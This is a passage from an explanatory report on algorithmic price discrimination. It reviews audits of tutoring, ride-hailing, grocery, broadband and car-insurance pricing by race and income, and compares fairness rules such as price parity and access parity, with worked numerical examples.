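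The proof assumes only two groups with simple demand, but the two solutions also appear when the seller must estimate the overall level of demand as well as its slope. In both versions, the harder-to-predict group doesn't benefit from the rule, because the seller's estimates and prices for that group stay the same. Elmachtoub and colleagues therefore also examine rules that apply directly to prices or sales, and compare the effects of imposing them when the seller estimates demand and when it sets prices.

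## What studies of real prices have found

Most of the price gaps described so far come from worked examples, simulations or lending. Checking whether shops charge some groups more is harder, because most retailers don't record their customers' race and outsiders can't see a retailer's demand model or sales. Researchers have to collect prices themselves and estimate who would have faced them.

### Collecting prices from outside

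The simplest method is to request a price from a website many times while changing one piece of information. Vafa, Haigh and two other Harvard students did this with 32,989 zip codes in August 2015 for *Price Discrimination in The Princeton Review's Online SAT Tutoring Service*. The web address of the company's price page ended in the customer's zip code, so they wrote a program that inserted each zip code in turn and saved the page. The cheapest tutoring package cost $2,760 in 74% of zip codes, $3,000 in 18% and $3,240 in 8%. An auditor can then match each price with census figures on the race and income of residents.

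This method can find only price differences that depend on the information the program changes. A program that varies only the zip code is shown the price that a shopper the seller doesn't know would get there. It misses coupons emailed to lapsed customers and prices based on past purchases. To find those, researchers need real customers' accounts or the seller's records, which companies sometimes have to give to regulators or city governments.

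### What area data can miss

If everyone in a zip code sees the same price, an auditor can calculate the gap between groups of residents from prices and census data. In the example where only location mattered, the price was $100 in zip 1 and $60 in zip 2. An auditor who knew only these prices and each group's population in each zip code would find the correct gap of $20.

Area data are unreliable for measuring the price gap between groups when neighbors pay different prices. In the example where only the group mattered, suppose the seller knows each customer's group and charges group A $100 and group B $60. The average price is $92 in zip 1, which has 800 A customers and 200 B customers, and $72 in zip 2, which has 300 and 700. An auditor who assumed that everyone paid the local average would calculate a gap of about $10, when the real gap is $40.

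Many studies compare neighborhoods instead of people, which can exaggerate the gap between groups. In the example where only location mattered, the price is $40 higher in the mostly group A zip code than in the mostly group B one. The groups' average prices differ by only $20, because many members of each group live in the zip code where the other group is the majority.

### Guessing race from names and addresses

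An auditor who has a list of customers but doesn't know their race can estimate it. A widely used method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines each person's surname with their address. It calculates the chance that someone with surname s who lives in area g belongs to group r as

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

Here P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of group r's members who live in area g. The sum covers every group r′.

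Suppose everyone is either Black or white, and 40% of people with a certain surname are Black. A person with that surname lives in a neighborhood that is home to 1% of the state's Black residents and 0.1% of its white residents. The formula gives an 87% chance that this person is Black. If the neighborhood's two shares were swapped, the chance would be 6%.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested what happens when auditors assign everyone to their most likely group. They applied a version of the method that also uses first names to 1.85 million North Carolina voters whose self-reported race is on public record. They gave each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for their zip code, age and sex. The premiums were all for a driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord, so they could differ between racial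 groups only because of zip code, age or sex.

| Extra monthly premium compared with white voters | Self-reported race | Expected if only mislabeling mattered | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic voters | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian voters | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

Mislabeling by itself makes a gap look smaller because it mixes the groups. The method labeled 32% of Black voters as white, and 22% of the voters it labeled as Black were white. These mistakes alone would have reduced the estimated Black-white gap by about a third.

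Instead, the estimated gap was 29% too large, because the mistakes weren't random. The method relies partly on addresses, so it tends to label white people in mostly Black neighborhoods as Black, and Black people in mostly white neighborhoods as white. The labeled groups therefore look more segregated than the real ones, which exaggerates any difference that comes from location. In the two-zip example, an auditor who assigned everyone to the majority group in their zip code would calculate a gap of $40 instead of $20.

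For Asian voters, mislabeling had the stronger effect and the estimated gap was 14% too small, so an auditor can't correct estimates by assuming they are always too large or always too small. Adjusting for local conditions may not correct the error either. When Xin and colleagues controlled for age, sex, and local income, poverty and unemployment, using estimated race still overstated the Black-white gap by 31%.

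### The Princeton Review

Larson and colleagues followed up on the Harvard students' discovery by testing whether the Princeton Review's prices differed by race and income. They collected prices for the company's most expensive online package, which cost $6,600, $7,200, $7,800 or $8,400, and matched them with census data for 26,892 areas. They left out another 6,252 areas where the data were missing or unreliable.

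Asians were 1.8 times as likely as non-Asians to live where the price was above $6,600, and income did not explain the difference. Asians were 2.2 times as likely as others to face a higher price in areas with a median income below the national figure of $53,046, and 1.4 times as likely in richer areas. High-income areas, which Larson and colleagues defined as those with a median above $73,632, were about twice as likely as other areas to have a higher price.

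These ratios measure how often people faced a higher price, not how much more they paid. Suppose 30% of non-Asians and 54% of Asians lived in the higher-priced areas, and both groups faced prices there that averaged $900 above the lowest price. Asians would be 1.8 times as likely to face a higher price, but their average price would be only $216, or about 3%, higher. The highest price was only 27% above the lowest, so Sweeney was wrong to write later, in *Investigation Plan*, that Asians were likely to pay almost twice as much as other groups.

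The company set its prices for large regions, some of which covered several states. The package cost $8,400 everywhere in New York City and on Long Island, and $7,200 in most of California. Because the regions were so large, some local prices did not match local incomes. One zip code in Flushing, Queens, where 71% of residents were Asian and the median income was $41,884, had the highest price, while wealthy parts of Dallas had the lowest.

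It also makes the statistical evidence weaker than a sample of 26,892 areas would normally provide, because the company made far fewer separate pricing decisions. A few decisions to charge more in places where many Asian Americans happen to live could have produced the whole pattern. Leaving out the New York area did not change the results much, so the pricing decision there wasn't responsible.

The Princeton Review told ProPublica, the news organization that analyzed its prices, that the prices reflected the "costs of running our business and the competitive attributes of the given market". The company said that tutors usually lived in the same areas as their students, so online prices followed the local cost of tutors, and it called the differences between groups incidental. Vafa and colleagues had assumed that online students everywhere used the same pool of tutors, so costs would not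 vary by location. Nobody outside the company had the data to determine which account was correct.

If tutors' pay did vary, part of the price difference reflected costs and was not price discrimination in the economist's sense. But "competitive attributes" presumably include the number of competing tutoring companies, which affects what customers are willing to pay, so the company may have priced partly by willingness to pay. There is no evidence that it used a demand model or data about individual customers. The case shows that a simple regional price list can produce a racial gap in prices.

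No published study has established whether the gap lasted. When Sweeney looked at the website in 2019, it seemed to infer visitors' locations from their internet connections, so the 2015 method no longer worked. Sweeney proposed new ways to test the prices but reported no results.

### Ride-hailing in Chicago

Chicago requires ride-hailing companies to report their trips to the city, which publishes the data without identifying riders. Pandey and Caliskan (2020), in *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms*, analyzed about 68 million trips from November 2018 to September 2019, excluding shared rides and incomplete records. They calculated the average fare per mile in each census tract and compared tracts with different populations.

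They reported the differences as effect sizes. To compare tracts by race, for example, they chose a threshold such as 20% non-white residents. They subtracted the average fare per mile in tracts above the threshold from the average in tracts below it, and divided the difference by the standard deviation. They repeated this for other thresholds and combined the results. A negative number means fares per mile were higher where the group made up more of the population. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

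| Share of the tract's residents or homes | Ride-hailing, by pickup | Ride-hailing, by drop-off | Taxis, by drop-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white | −0.22 | −0.32 | (0.07) |
| Below the poverty line | −0.19 | −0.28 | (0.05) |
| Over 40 years old | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| High school education or less | 0.24 | (0.15) | 0.41 |
| Homes below the median price | 0.23 | (0.19) | 0.32 |

Parentheses mark results that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

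Ride-hailing fares per mile were slightly higher in neighborhoods with more non-white residents or more people living in poverty. The difference between younger and older neighborhoods was much larger. But fares per mile were lower for pickups in neighborhoods with more cheap homes or fewer people educated beyond high school.

Fares per mile tend to be higher on short trips, because companies usually charge a base fare on top of the rate for distance. Yellow Cab, a Chicago taxi company, charged $3.25 plus $2.25 per mile, so a two-mile trip cost $3.88 per mile and an eight-mile trip cost $2.66 per mile. People in a neighborhood where trips are shorter would therefore pay more per mile even if every trip in the city followed the same formula. Pandey and Caliskan did not adjust for trip length. If residents of non-white neighborhoods took longer trips than others, as Pandey and Caliskan suggest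 they may have to, the longer trips would have lowered their fares per mile and hidden part of the gap.

The taxi data are some evidence that trip length isn't the whole explanation. Taxis also charge a base fare, but their fares per mile were not clearly related to a neighborhood's racial makeup or poverty. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the taxi data covered only 820 tracts, compared with 1,159 for ride-hailing, and people may use taxis for different kinds of trips.

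Slow traffic could explain much of the difference in fares by drop-off location. Ride-hailing companies charge for minutes as well as miles, and trips that ended in neighborhoods with more non-white residents took longer per mile. The effect size for time per mile was −0.31, almost the same as the −0.32 for fares. For poverty, the two figures were −0.25 and −0.28. For pickups, the link between race and time per mile was weaker and could have been due to chance.

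A shortage of drivers is another possible cause. Prices surge when there are too few drivers for the number of requests. Neighborhoods with more non-white residents had fewer trips, so heavy demand alone doesn't explain their higher fares. Drivers may avoid some areas because of crime or prejudice, or because the companies pay them bonuses to work elsewhere. Pandey and Caliskan couldn't test these explanations because the city's data don't include the number of available drivers or the requests that didn't lead to a trip.

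The fares were also averaged by neighborhood rather than by rider. Each tract had one average fare, whether it had a few trips or many thousands, and only 14% of trips took place in mostly non-white neighborhoods. The city publishes no data on riders' race, so the figures can't show whether Black and white riders paid different fares on average.

The study's title refers to "price discrimination algorithms", but the study offers no evidence that the companies estimated what individual riders would pay. Distance, time, traffic and local supply could produce all of these differences, so the differences fit dynamic pricing better than personalized pricing. Dynamic pricing can still produce a gap between groups based on location, because the price gap formula applies whatever the reason prices vary from place to place.

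Later studies of Chicago have not settled the question. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Bias in Ride-Hailing Pricing for Equitable Policy Making*, Saxena, Zhang and Shahabi (2023) started from the earlier result and designed discounts for disadvantaged neighborhoods. They had to estimate when surge pricing was in effect, because the city's data don't record it.

In *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used 81 million trips from 2023 to build a model that predicts ride-hailing fares from distance, duration, time and location. They applied it to 5.8 million taxi trips and found that ride-hailing would clearly have been cheaper for about 15% of them and clearly more expensive for about 1%. They didn't compare neighborhoods by race, but researchers could use a similar model without location to test whether fares in non-white neighborhoods are higher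 than predicted from distance, duration and time. Trip length and traffic would not explain such a gap.

The pattern may also have changed. *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers Earning and Work Patterns* (2025) reports that in 2023, trips on Chicago's South Side and in the city's far southeast and southwest cost substantially less than trips elsewhere. The difference was much smaller in 2019. Many of the city's non-white and poor neighborhoods lie south of the business district. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because short trips can cost less in total but more per mile.

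### Instacart's price tests

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) measured how much Instacart's prices differed between customers shopping at the same store at the same time. Groundwork brought together volunteers in September 2025, in partnership with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union. In each of five tests, the volunteers put the same 18 to 20 products from one store into their carts and took screenshots of the prices. Of the 437 participants, 193 submitted complete and correct data.

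About three-quarters of the products had more than one price. For those products, the highest price was 13% above the lowest on average, and up to 23% above it. A dozen eggs at a Safeway in Washington, D.C., cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. The total price of a basket differed less, by about 7% on average.

Groundwork Collaborative estimated that these differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, or 7% of what Instacart says such a household spends on groceries. A household would pay that much more than another only if it kept seeing the highest prices and the other kept seeing the lowest. If Instacart regularly reassigned customers at random, most of the difference would even out over time.

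The researchers also compared prices by race, income, age and gender. The differences in average prices were small and not statistically significant, and remained so when the researchers controlled for several characteristics at once. But the volunteers weren't representative of the US population. The organizers recruited most of them through Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union, and volunteers had to be comfortable with video calls and screenshots.

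*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) points out that failing to detect a gap also doesn't prove there was none. Basket totals at a Target in Ohio had a standard deviation of about 2.5%, which gives a rough idea of what the tests could detect. If the other stores were similar and 40 of the 193 shoppers belonged to a particular group, the tests would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 1.2%, or $1.20 on a $100 basket. They would probably have detected a large racial gap among these volunteers but could easily have missed a small one.

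Instacart said that it assigned prices to customers at random and used no personal or demographic data, and several details support this. Shoppers at each store fell into a few groups, and everyone in a group saw the same prices. Individual pricing would probably have produced more variety. One shopper with the cheapest basket overall saw the highest price for peanut butter. When 14 volunteers did the test together in a conference room, their prices varied as much as those of volunteers around the country, so the shopper's location probably didn't matter.

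If prices are random, no group pays more on average, except by chance. But Instacart also said that it assigned customers by product category and location. Everyone in each test shopped at the same store, so the researchers couldn't tell whether average prices differed between stores in richer and poorer neighborhoods. Instacart added that brands advertising on its service may use data on customers' behavior to decide who gets a discount, which the study did not examine separately.

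Random tests can also be a step toward personalized prices because they provide the data for a demand model, as they did at ZipRecruiter. Instacart's chief executive told investors in 2024 that its software helped identify which products customers were more price-sensitive about. That would let a store set different prices for different products without treating customers differently. Instacart ended the tests on December 22, 2025, according to the Associated Press's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025).

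### Internet service at the same price

A seller can treat neighborhoods unequally while charging them the same price. The Markup, a data journalism organization, compared the internet plans that large US providers offered at different addresses and found that poorer and less white neighborhoods were offered slower service for the same price, according to Fortune (2022). In Las Vegas, almost half of CenturyLink's offers were too slow to meet the federal definition of broadband, and these were concentrated in the city's poorer and least white areas.

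An audit of monthly prices alone would have found no gap. Suppose two neighborhoods both pay $50 a month, but the first gets 100 megabits per second and the second gets 10. The first pays $0.50 for each megabit per second, and the second pays $5. This comparison exaggerates the difference in value, since most people would not pay ten times as much for a connection that is ten times as fast, but comparing only monthly prices understates it.

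CenturyLink's parent company, Lumen, called the analysis "deeply flawed" but did not explain why. The slow offers may reflect older cables that would be expensive to replace. A provider may also see little reason to replace old cables where it has no competitors, or where it expects few people to pay for faster service. Comparing offers by address can't distinguish between these three explanations, and only the last two involve customers' willingness to pay.

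### Allstate's plan for car insurance

A regulatory filing can show how a company planned to set prices, which price quotes alone cannot. In 2014, the insurer Allstate asked Maryland's regulators to approve a new way of adjusting car insurance premiums. Allstate had calculated an ideal price for each customer and planned to move people toward it at a pace set by a "retention model", which the company said would keep customers from canceling over sudden increases. The model used dozens of variables related to how willing customers were to pay more and how likely they were to cancel, according to Consumer Reports (2020). Someone due for a large increase might avoid it if Allstate expected them to shop around.

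Allstate answered the regulators' questions with thousands of pages of documents, including the planned price change for each customer. The Markup (2020) and Consumer Reports analyzed these data and found that the complicated model would give the largest increases to people who already paid high premiums. In a separate account of the methods, The Markup (2020) explained that other customers with the same ideal price but lower current premiums would pay at most 5.02% more. Someone who paid $1,000 a year would pay no more than about $1,050, however high their ideal price was. The plan would also have severely limited the discounts for customers with high premiums.

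The customers facing the largest increases were disproportionately men, people aged 41 to 62, and residents of communities that were more than 75% non-white. The Markup thought the age pattern probably arose because this age group already had the highest typical premiums. If so, the plan would have worked like the example where only location mattered, with the current premium in place of the zip code. It would have applied the same rule to everyone but raised premiums more for some groups because more of their members already had high premiums. The finding about non-white communities is based on where customers lived, so it doesn't show their own race.

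Of the cases in this section, this is the strongest evidence that a company planned to set individual prices based on how it expected customers to react. It doesn't show that anyone in Maryland paid those prices, because the state rejected the plan. Ten other states allowed Allstate to use a retention model, according to Consumer Reports (2020), but The Markup could not determine whether those models had the same effect. The Markup (2022) later reported on allegations in newly public documents that Allstate had overcharged loyal customers in California by $1 billion.

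### Car insurance quotes in Illinois

Huang and Hooker examined 2017 quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. All 34 quoted higher premiums in zip codes with many minority residents than in white zip codes with comparable risk and geography. The difference ranged from $34 to $158 a year across insurers.

They also tested whether the insurers' other pricing variables stood in for race. Like Pope and Sydnor, they compared a variable's estimated effect on price with and without race in the model. If adding race changed the effect substantially, the variable was partly a proxy for race.

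The two estimates come from the same prices, so their errors tend to be correlated. Auditors usually treat the estimates as independent when they test whether such a change could be due to chance, which makes the change look more uncertain than it is. An audit can therefore miss proxies even when it has the right data. The usual formula flagged none of the 34 insurers. With a corrected formula, the change was statistically significant for all 34, and for 16 of them it was also larger than the threshold Huang and Hooker had set.

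Huang and Hooker present these results to demonstrate their method, not to judge any insurer. Their data describe zip codes, not individual drivers, and an insurer's own records may reveal differences in risk that their measures missed. Even if the gap doesn't reflect risk, the quotes aren't enough to determine whether the insurers charged more because customers in those areas were less likely to switch.

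### What each study established

The researchers who studied retail prices did not have access to any seller's demand model. The Staples case probably comes closest to showing that a retailer set prices based on the alternatives customers had. The table below compares the cases in this section.

| What was priced | Data that set the price | Who faced higher prices | Evidence that estimated willingness to pay was the cause |
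|---|---|---|---|
| Online tutoring (Larson and colleagues) | Zip code, grouped into large regions | Asians and high-income areas | Weak: the company cited local competition, but also costs |
| Ride-hailing in Chicago (Pandey and Caliskan) | Trip distance and time, plus local supply and demand | Neighborhoods with more non-white, poor or young residents, per mile | None |
| Groceries on Instacart (Groundwork Collaborative) | Random assignment, according to the company | No group, as far as a small sample could show | None |
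| Home internet (Fortune) | Address | Poorer and less white areas, which got slower service for the same price | None |
| Car insurance in Maryland (The Markup) | Ideal price, current premium and expected reaction to an increase | Men, people aged 41–62 and mostly non-white communities, through larger planned increases | Strong, but the state rejected the plan |
| Car insurance in Illinois (Huang and Hooker) | Insurers' rating formulas, including zip code | Zip codes with many minority residents | None |
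| Car insurance in North Carolina (Xin and colleagues) | Zip code, age and sex, for a standard driver | Black, Hispanic and Asian voters | None |

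## Changing the pricing algorithm, and what each change costs

A seller can shrink a price gap by changing the data its model uses, the way it estimates demand or the final prices. Most of these changes raise prices for some customers, often including members of the group that had been paying less.

The baseline is the two-zip example in which only location matters. With prices of $100 in one zip and $60 in the other, the average price is $92 for group A's 2,000 customers and $72 for group B's 3,000. Half of each group buys, and the seller takes in $200,000.

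### Dropping suspect covariates

The simplest change is to delete a covariate that correlates with group membership. Without the zip code, the seller in the example can't tell its customers apart, so it charges everyone $75. The price gap disappears, and revenue falls by 6.25%, to $187,500. Group A's average price drops by $17, but group B's rises by $3, and fewer of its members buy.

Consumer surplus rises from $23.00 to $32.94 per customer in group A and falls from $18.00 to $17.63 in group B. Group B's average loss is small, but its members see larger changes. The 900 who live in zip 1 pay $25 less than before, and the 2,100 in zip 2 pay $15 more.

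A seller can delete a covariate without knowing anyone's group, but it needs group data, or help from an auditor who has that data, to decide which covariates to delete and to check whether the gap has closed. As earlier examples showed, deleting one of many covariates may do little to close the gap and can even widen it.

### Removing only the group's influence

Pope and Sydnor's method averages out the group's effect on prices and needs group data only for past customers. In the example where only the group matters, everyone pays $77 instead of $88 or $68 depending on zip code.

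Removing a proxy can hurt the group that had been paying less, as that change does. Group A's average price falls from $83 to $77, but group B's rises from $73 to $77, and the share of group B that buys falls from 39% to 36%. The 200 group B customers in zip 1 pay $11 less because the seller no longer treats them as typical residents of a mostly-A area. The other 700 had been getting a low price because the seller treated them as typical of their own area, and they now pay $9 more.

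Other methods remove group information while the algorithm is learning. Ascarza and Israeli (2022), in *Eliminating Unintended Bias in Personalized Policies*, adapt decision trees, which repeatedly divide customers into branches that respond differently to an offer. They penalize any division that would give the two branches different mixes of protected groups. In the two-zip example, dividing customers by zip code would create one branch that is 64% group A and another that is 16%. A strong enough penalty would prevent this division and leave the single price of $75. With more covariates, the tree could still divide customers by those unrelated to group.

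*Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations* trains two models against each other. The first summarizes each customer's data and sets a price from the summary, while the second predicts the customer's gender from the same summary. The first model is trained to increase profit and make the gender predictions fail, with a penalty for any remaining difference in average prices between genders. The method needs customers' gender for training but not for setting prices.

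In tests on a Slovak social network, a version of this method that set prices without using friendship data made 73% more profit than a single price. The average gap between men and women was only 0.27, compared with a profit of 10.21 per customer. However, the researchers invented the demand function and assumed that customers buy more when they pay less than their friends. The tests show that the method can find profitable variation unrelated to gender when it exists, but not how much of it a real retailer would find.

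### Requiring price parity

A regulator or the seller can require equal average prices across groups instead of restricting the data. With two zip codes, the gap between the groups' average prices is half the difference between the two zip codes' prices, so a seller that doesn't use group membership can equalize the averages only by charging one price. For that seller, the requirement has the same effects as deleting the zip code from the data.

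A seller that is allowed to use group membership in its pricing can equalize average prices more cheaply by cutting all of group A's prices by 14% and raising all of group B's by 9.5%, which brings both averages to about $79.

| | Original prices | One price | Group-aware parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's price in zips 1 and 2 | $100, $60 | $75, $75 | $86, $51 |
| Group B's price in zips 1 and 2 | $100, $60 | $75, $75 | $110, $66 |
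| Average price for A and B | $92, $72 | $75, $75 | $79, $79 |
| Share of A and B that buys | 50%, 50% | 57.5%, 45% | 57%, 45% |
| Surplus per customer in A and B | $23.00, $18.00 | $32.94, $17.63 | $30.04, $14.73 |
| Revenue | $200,000 | $187,500 | $197,143 |

Group-aware parity costs the seller only 1.4% of its revenue, because the seller can still charge more in zip 1, where customers are willing to pay more. But in zip 1, a group B customer now pays $24 more than a group A neighbor with the same demand.

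Group B's surplus falls by 18% under this version, compared with 2% under the single price, although both satisfy the same condition. As with the single price, parity helps poorer customers only if group A is the poorer group.

### The parity-constrained price

Kallus and Zhou derive the most profitable prices for a seller whose price gap may not exceed a limit Γ. They assume that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. Let group a be the one with the higher average price, P(a) and P(b) the groups' shares of all customers, and s the share of customers lost per extra dollar. Their solution adds a penalty to the unconstrained price p\*:

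price for group a = p\*(x, a) − λ / (2s × P(a))

price for group b = p\*(x, b) + λ / (2s × P(b))

The penalty lowers every price in the higher-priced group and raises every price in the other. The smaller group's prices move more, because changing them affects fewer sales. Prices also move more where s is small, because changing the price by a dollar costs the seller less there.

The multiplier λ is just large enough to meet the limit Γ. It also measures the revenue per customer that the seller would lose by narrowing the gap by one more dollar. If every kind of customer has the same s and the original gap is G, the penalty lowers all of group a's prices by (G − Γ) × P(b) and raises all of group b's by (G − Γ) × P(a). With a gap of $20, a limit of zero and group A making up 40% of customers, A's prices would fall by $12 and B's would rise by $8, leaving both groups at $80.

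The expression for λ in Kallus and Zhou's theorem is exact only in this case. In the two-zip example, s is 1/200 in zip 1 and 1/120 in zip 2, so prices change by different dollar amounts in the two zip codes, and both groups end up at $79.

A group-blind seller can't give the two groups different penalties, so it adjusts prices according to each group's presence among customers with covariates x:

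price = p\*(x) − λ × h(x) / (2s), where h(x) = P(a | x)/P(a) − P(b | x)/P(b)

If both groups are equally likely to have covariates x, then h(x) is zero and the price doesn't change. The seller can therefore still vary prices by anything unrelated to the group. In the example, h is 0.64/0.4 − 0.36/0.6 = 1 in zip 1 and −1 in zip 2. Parity requires a λ of 0.25, which takes 25% off the price in zip 1 and adds 25% in zip 2, making both prices $75.

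At full parity, closing the last dollar of the gap costs a blind seller 25 cents per customer and a group-aware seller about 6 cents. For both, this marginal cost, λ, starts at zero and grows in proportion to the reduction in the gap, so closing half the gap costs a quarter as much as closing all of it. A blind seller could halve the gap to $10 by charging $87.50 and $67.50, which would cost it 1.6% of its revenue.

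Kallus and Zhou also state that if both groups have the same demand and the same s, the lower-priced group always does better under group-aware parity than under blind parity. This can't be right, because with a common s, neither version changes the average price across all customers. Each group therefore faces the same average price under both versions, so the lower-priced group can't pay less everywhere.

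### Requiring access parity

Access parity already holds in the example where only location matters, so a rule requiring it would leave the $20 price gap in place. It also holds in the example where only the group matters, if the seller is allowed to use the group when setting prices.

A group-blind seller in the second example would have to use location to lower prices for group B. The most profitable way to do so is to charge $103 in zip 1 and $36 in zip 2, instead of $88 and $68. About 58% of each group would then buy, but revenue would fall by 11% and the price gap between the groups would grow from $10 to $34. The 200 group B customers in zip 1 would face a price of $103, compared with $60 if the seller knew their group.

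Price parity and access parity can also require opposite price changes when each sale costs the seller money. If each sale costs $40 in the example where only location matters, the most profitable prices are $120 in zip 1 and $80 in zip 2. At those prices, 38.7% of group A buys, compared with 35.3% of group B. To equalize these shares, a blind seller would raise the price in zip 1 to $125 and cut it in zip 2 to $75. The gap between the groups' average prices would grow from $20 to $25. Profit and total consumer surplus would each fall by 0.7%, but group B's surplus would rise by 7% while group A's fell by 8%.

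A gentler approach is to reward the seller for every sale. Kallus and Zhou model this by having the seller maximize (p + λ) × D(p), as if each sale brought in an extra λ dollars. With straight-line demand, a reward of $20 lowers every price by $10. In the original example, prices would fall to $90 and $50, about 56% of group A and 57% of group B would buy, and revenue from customers would fall by 1.7%. Nobody would pay more, and the seller would need no group data. But the $20 price gap would remain, and someone would have to pay the reward unless the seller chose to accept the loss.

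### Four kinds of fairness that conflict

Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei (2022), in *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints*, study how fairness rules for pricing affect customers and sellers overall. They define fairness between two groups in four ways: equal prices, equal shares of each group buying, equal average surplus, or equal average willingness to pay among the people who don't buy. The last is meant to capture how much those people wanted the product.

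They prove that a seller can't satisfy all four if the groups' average willingness to pay differs. For any group charged a price p,

average willingness to pay = share who don't buy × nonbuyers' average + share who buy × p + average surplus

If all four measures were equal across groups, everything on the right would be equal too, so the averages on the left would have to match.

A seller can rarely equalize even two of the measures across groups at once. With straight-line demand, the only two that can be equal together are price and willingness to pay among nonbuyers. In the earlier example, where groups with cut-off prices of $200 and $120 both pay $80, the nonbuyers in each group would have paid $40 on average, although the shares who buy differ. With exponential demand, another common model, no two measures can be equal together unless the product is free.

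A regulator therefore has to choose one measure, and Cohen and colleagues find that the effects on customers and the seller depend on which one. With straight-line demand, moving the groups' prices closer together raises total consumer surplus by more than it lowers the seller's profit. Moving their shares of buyers closer together lowers both consumer surplus and profit. Equalizing surplus also lowers the sum of consumer surplus and profit.

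These results are totals, which can hide a loss for one group. In the two-zip example, the single price raises total consumer surplus by 19% because group A gains more than group B loses. In the example with a $40 cost, access parity lowers the total, but group B gains. Someone who cares mainly about the group with less access might reasonably choose the rule with the lower total.

Price parity can also backfire if the groups differ greatly. Suppose two equally large groups have cut-off prices of $400 and $60, and sales cost the seller nothing. With separate prices, the seller would charge them $200 and $30, and half of each group would buy. If it had to charge everyone the same price, it would choose $200, because a price low enough to attract the second group would give up too much revenue from the first. Nobody in the second group would buy, the first group would pay the same as before,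 and the seller would earn less.

The seller would keep serving both groups under a partial rule that required it to close no more than about half of the $170 gap. At that limit, it would charge the first group about $128 and the second about $41. Total consumer surplus would be much higher than at the original prices, although the second group's would be lower. Cohen and colleagues find that total consumer surplus peaks just before the rule becomes strict enough to make the seller abandon a group, so a regulator that tries to maximize it risks going too far and causing the worst result.

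Requiring nonbuyers in both groups to have the same average willingness to pay removes the seller's incentive to price out the second group. If nobody in that group buys, its nonbuyers are willing to pay $30 on average, and charging them more can't raise that average. The seller has to cut the first group's price instead. In this example, it would charge everyone $52 and lose more than half of its revenue.

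Cohen and colleagues extend their analysis to a seller that sets prices without using the protected attribute. Moving average prices closer together still increases the combined benefit to customers and the seller, but the other three rules can increase or reduce it. They also describe a case in which prices set this way can't narrow an access gap, but with their figures both groups buy at the same rate whatever the prices, so there is no gap to narrow.

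Computer tests with other demand curves mostly gave similar results. All of them assume that the seller has no competitors and knows each group's demand exactly.

### Banning group data or requiring parity

*Algorithmic Pricing with Protected Consumer Characteristics* compares a ban on using protected attributes with a parity rule, which lets the seller use all of its data but requires equal average prices across groups. In its theoretical model, the parity rule can leave both the seller and its customers better off than the ban does. This happens when group data make the seller's other data more informative, especially if the protected group is small and the seller could otherwise extract more from its members.

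Customers can gain from such a change if better data lead the seller to serve people it had priced out. Suppose half of each group has a cut-off price of $400 and the other half has one of $60. Buying in bulk indicates a high cut-off in group A but a low one in group B. If the groups are equally large, a seller that can't use group membership learns nothing from bulk buying, so it charges everyone $200 and sells nothing to the $60 customers. A seller that can use group membership charges the $400 customers $200 and the $60 customers $30. The average price is then $115 in both groups, nobody pays more than before, and the seller earns more.

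Neither two-zip example has this feature. In both, moving from a ban to parity would cost the seller money and raise group B's average price.

The paper also finds that parity may work better when customers can choose whether to accept personalized pricing, because more of them may take part. Its conclusions hold when the seller can pay to make its targeting more accurate. They are theoretical, and a regulator would need to know a lot about demand in each group to tell whether a particular market meets the conditions. The rule also works only if the seller knows which groups customers belong to and the law allows it to use that information.

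### Constraining the demand model or the prices

Sellers often have one team that estimates demand and another that sets prices. Elmachtoub and colleagues compare imposing a fairness rule on the demand estimates with imposing it on the prices. In the first approach, the seller distorts its demand model just enough that the most profitable prices under that model satisfy the rule. In the second, it estimates demand as accurately as it can and then restricts the prices.

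Suppose two groups of equal size have cut-off prices of $200 and $120, and a rule requires the seller to halve the $40 gap between the prices it charges them.

| | First group's price | Second group's price | Seller's revenue | Total consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $100.00 | $60.00 | – | – |
| Distort the demand model | $84.20 | $64.20 | −1.7% | +16% |
| Restrict the prices | $87.50 | $67.50 | −1.6% | +8% |

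Distorting the model makes both groups' prices $3.30 lower than restricting the prices directly, and costs the seller almost the same. The best price is inversely proportional to the estimated price sensitivity, so raising the first group's low estimate slightly lowers its price a lot. The model that best fits past sales while satisfying the rule therefore narrows the price gap mostly by lowering the higher price.

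This calculation assumes that the seller charged both groups similar prices in the past. When past prices and market sizes are similar, restricting the prices is better for customers than distorting the model. Elmachtoub and colleagues show that this ranking can reverse if either differs between the groups. It also reverses for access parity.

They tested both approaches on the Swedish vaccine survey that Kallus and Zhou also used, with low-income and high-income people as the two groups. Distorting the model to close 40% of the price gap reduced profit by 0.65% and raised consumer surplus by 11%. Restricting the prices changed profit and consumer surplus by less than 0.1% each, even when it closed the whole gap.

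Distorting the model to close 40% of the access gap cost 11% of profit and 43% of consumer surplus. Restricting the prices instead cost less than 0.5% of each, even when it closed the gap completely.

These figures are rough because Elmachtoub and colleagues simulated the purchases from a fitted model and evaluated the results on about 230 people, a fifth of the 1,151 in the data. The results for access parity were also erratic. When they distorted the model to close the whole access gap, consumer surplus rose by 11% instead of falling.

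Both approaches require group data for past customers. Distorting the demand model lets the pricing team keep maximizing profit without knowing about the rule, but the distorted model could mislead anyone who uses it for another purpose, such as planning stock.

### Customers who misstate their group

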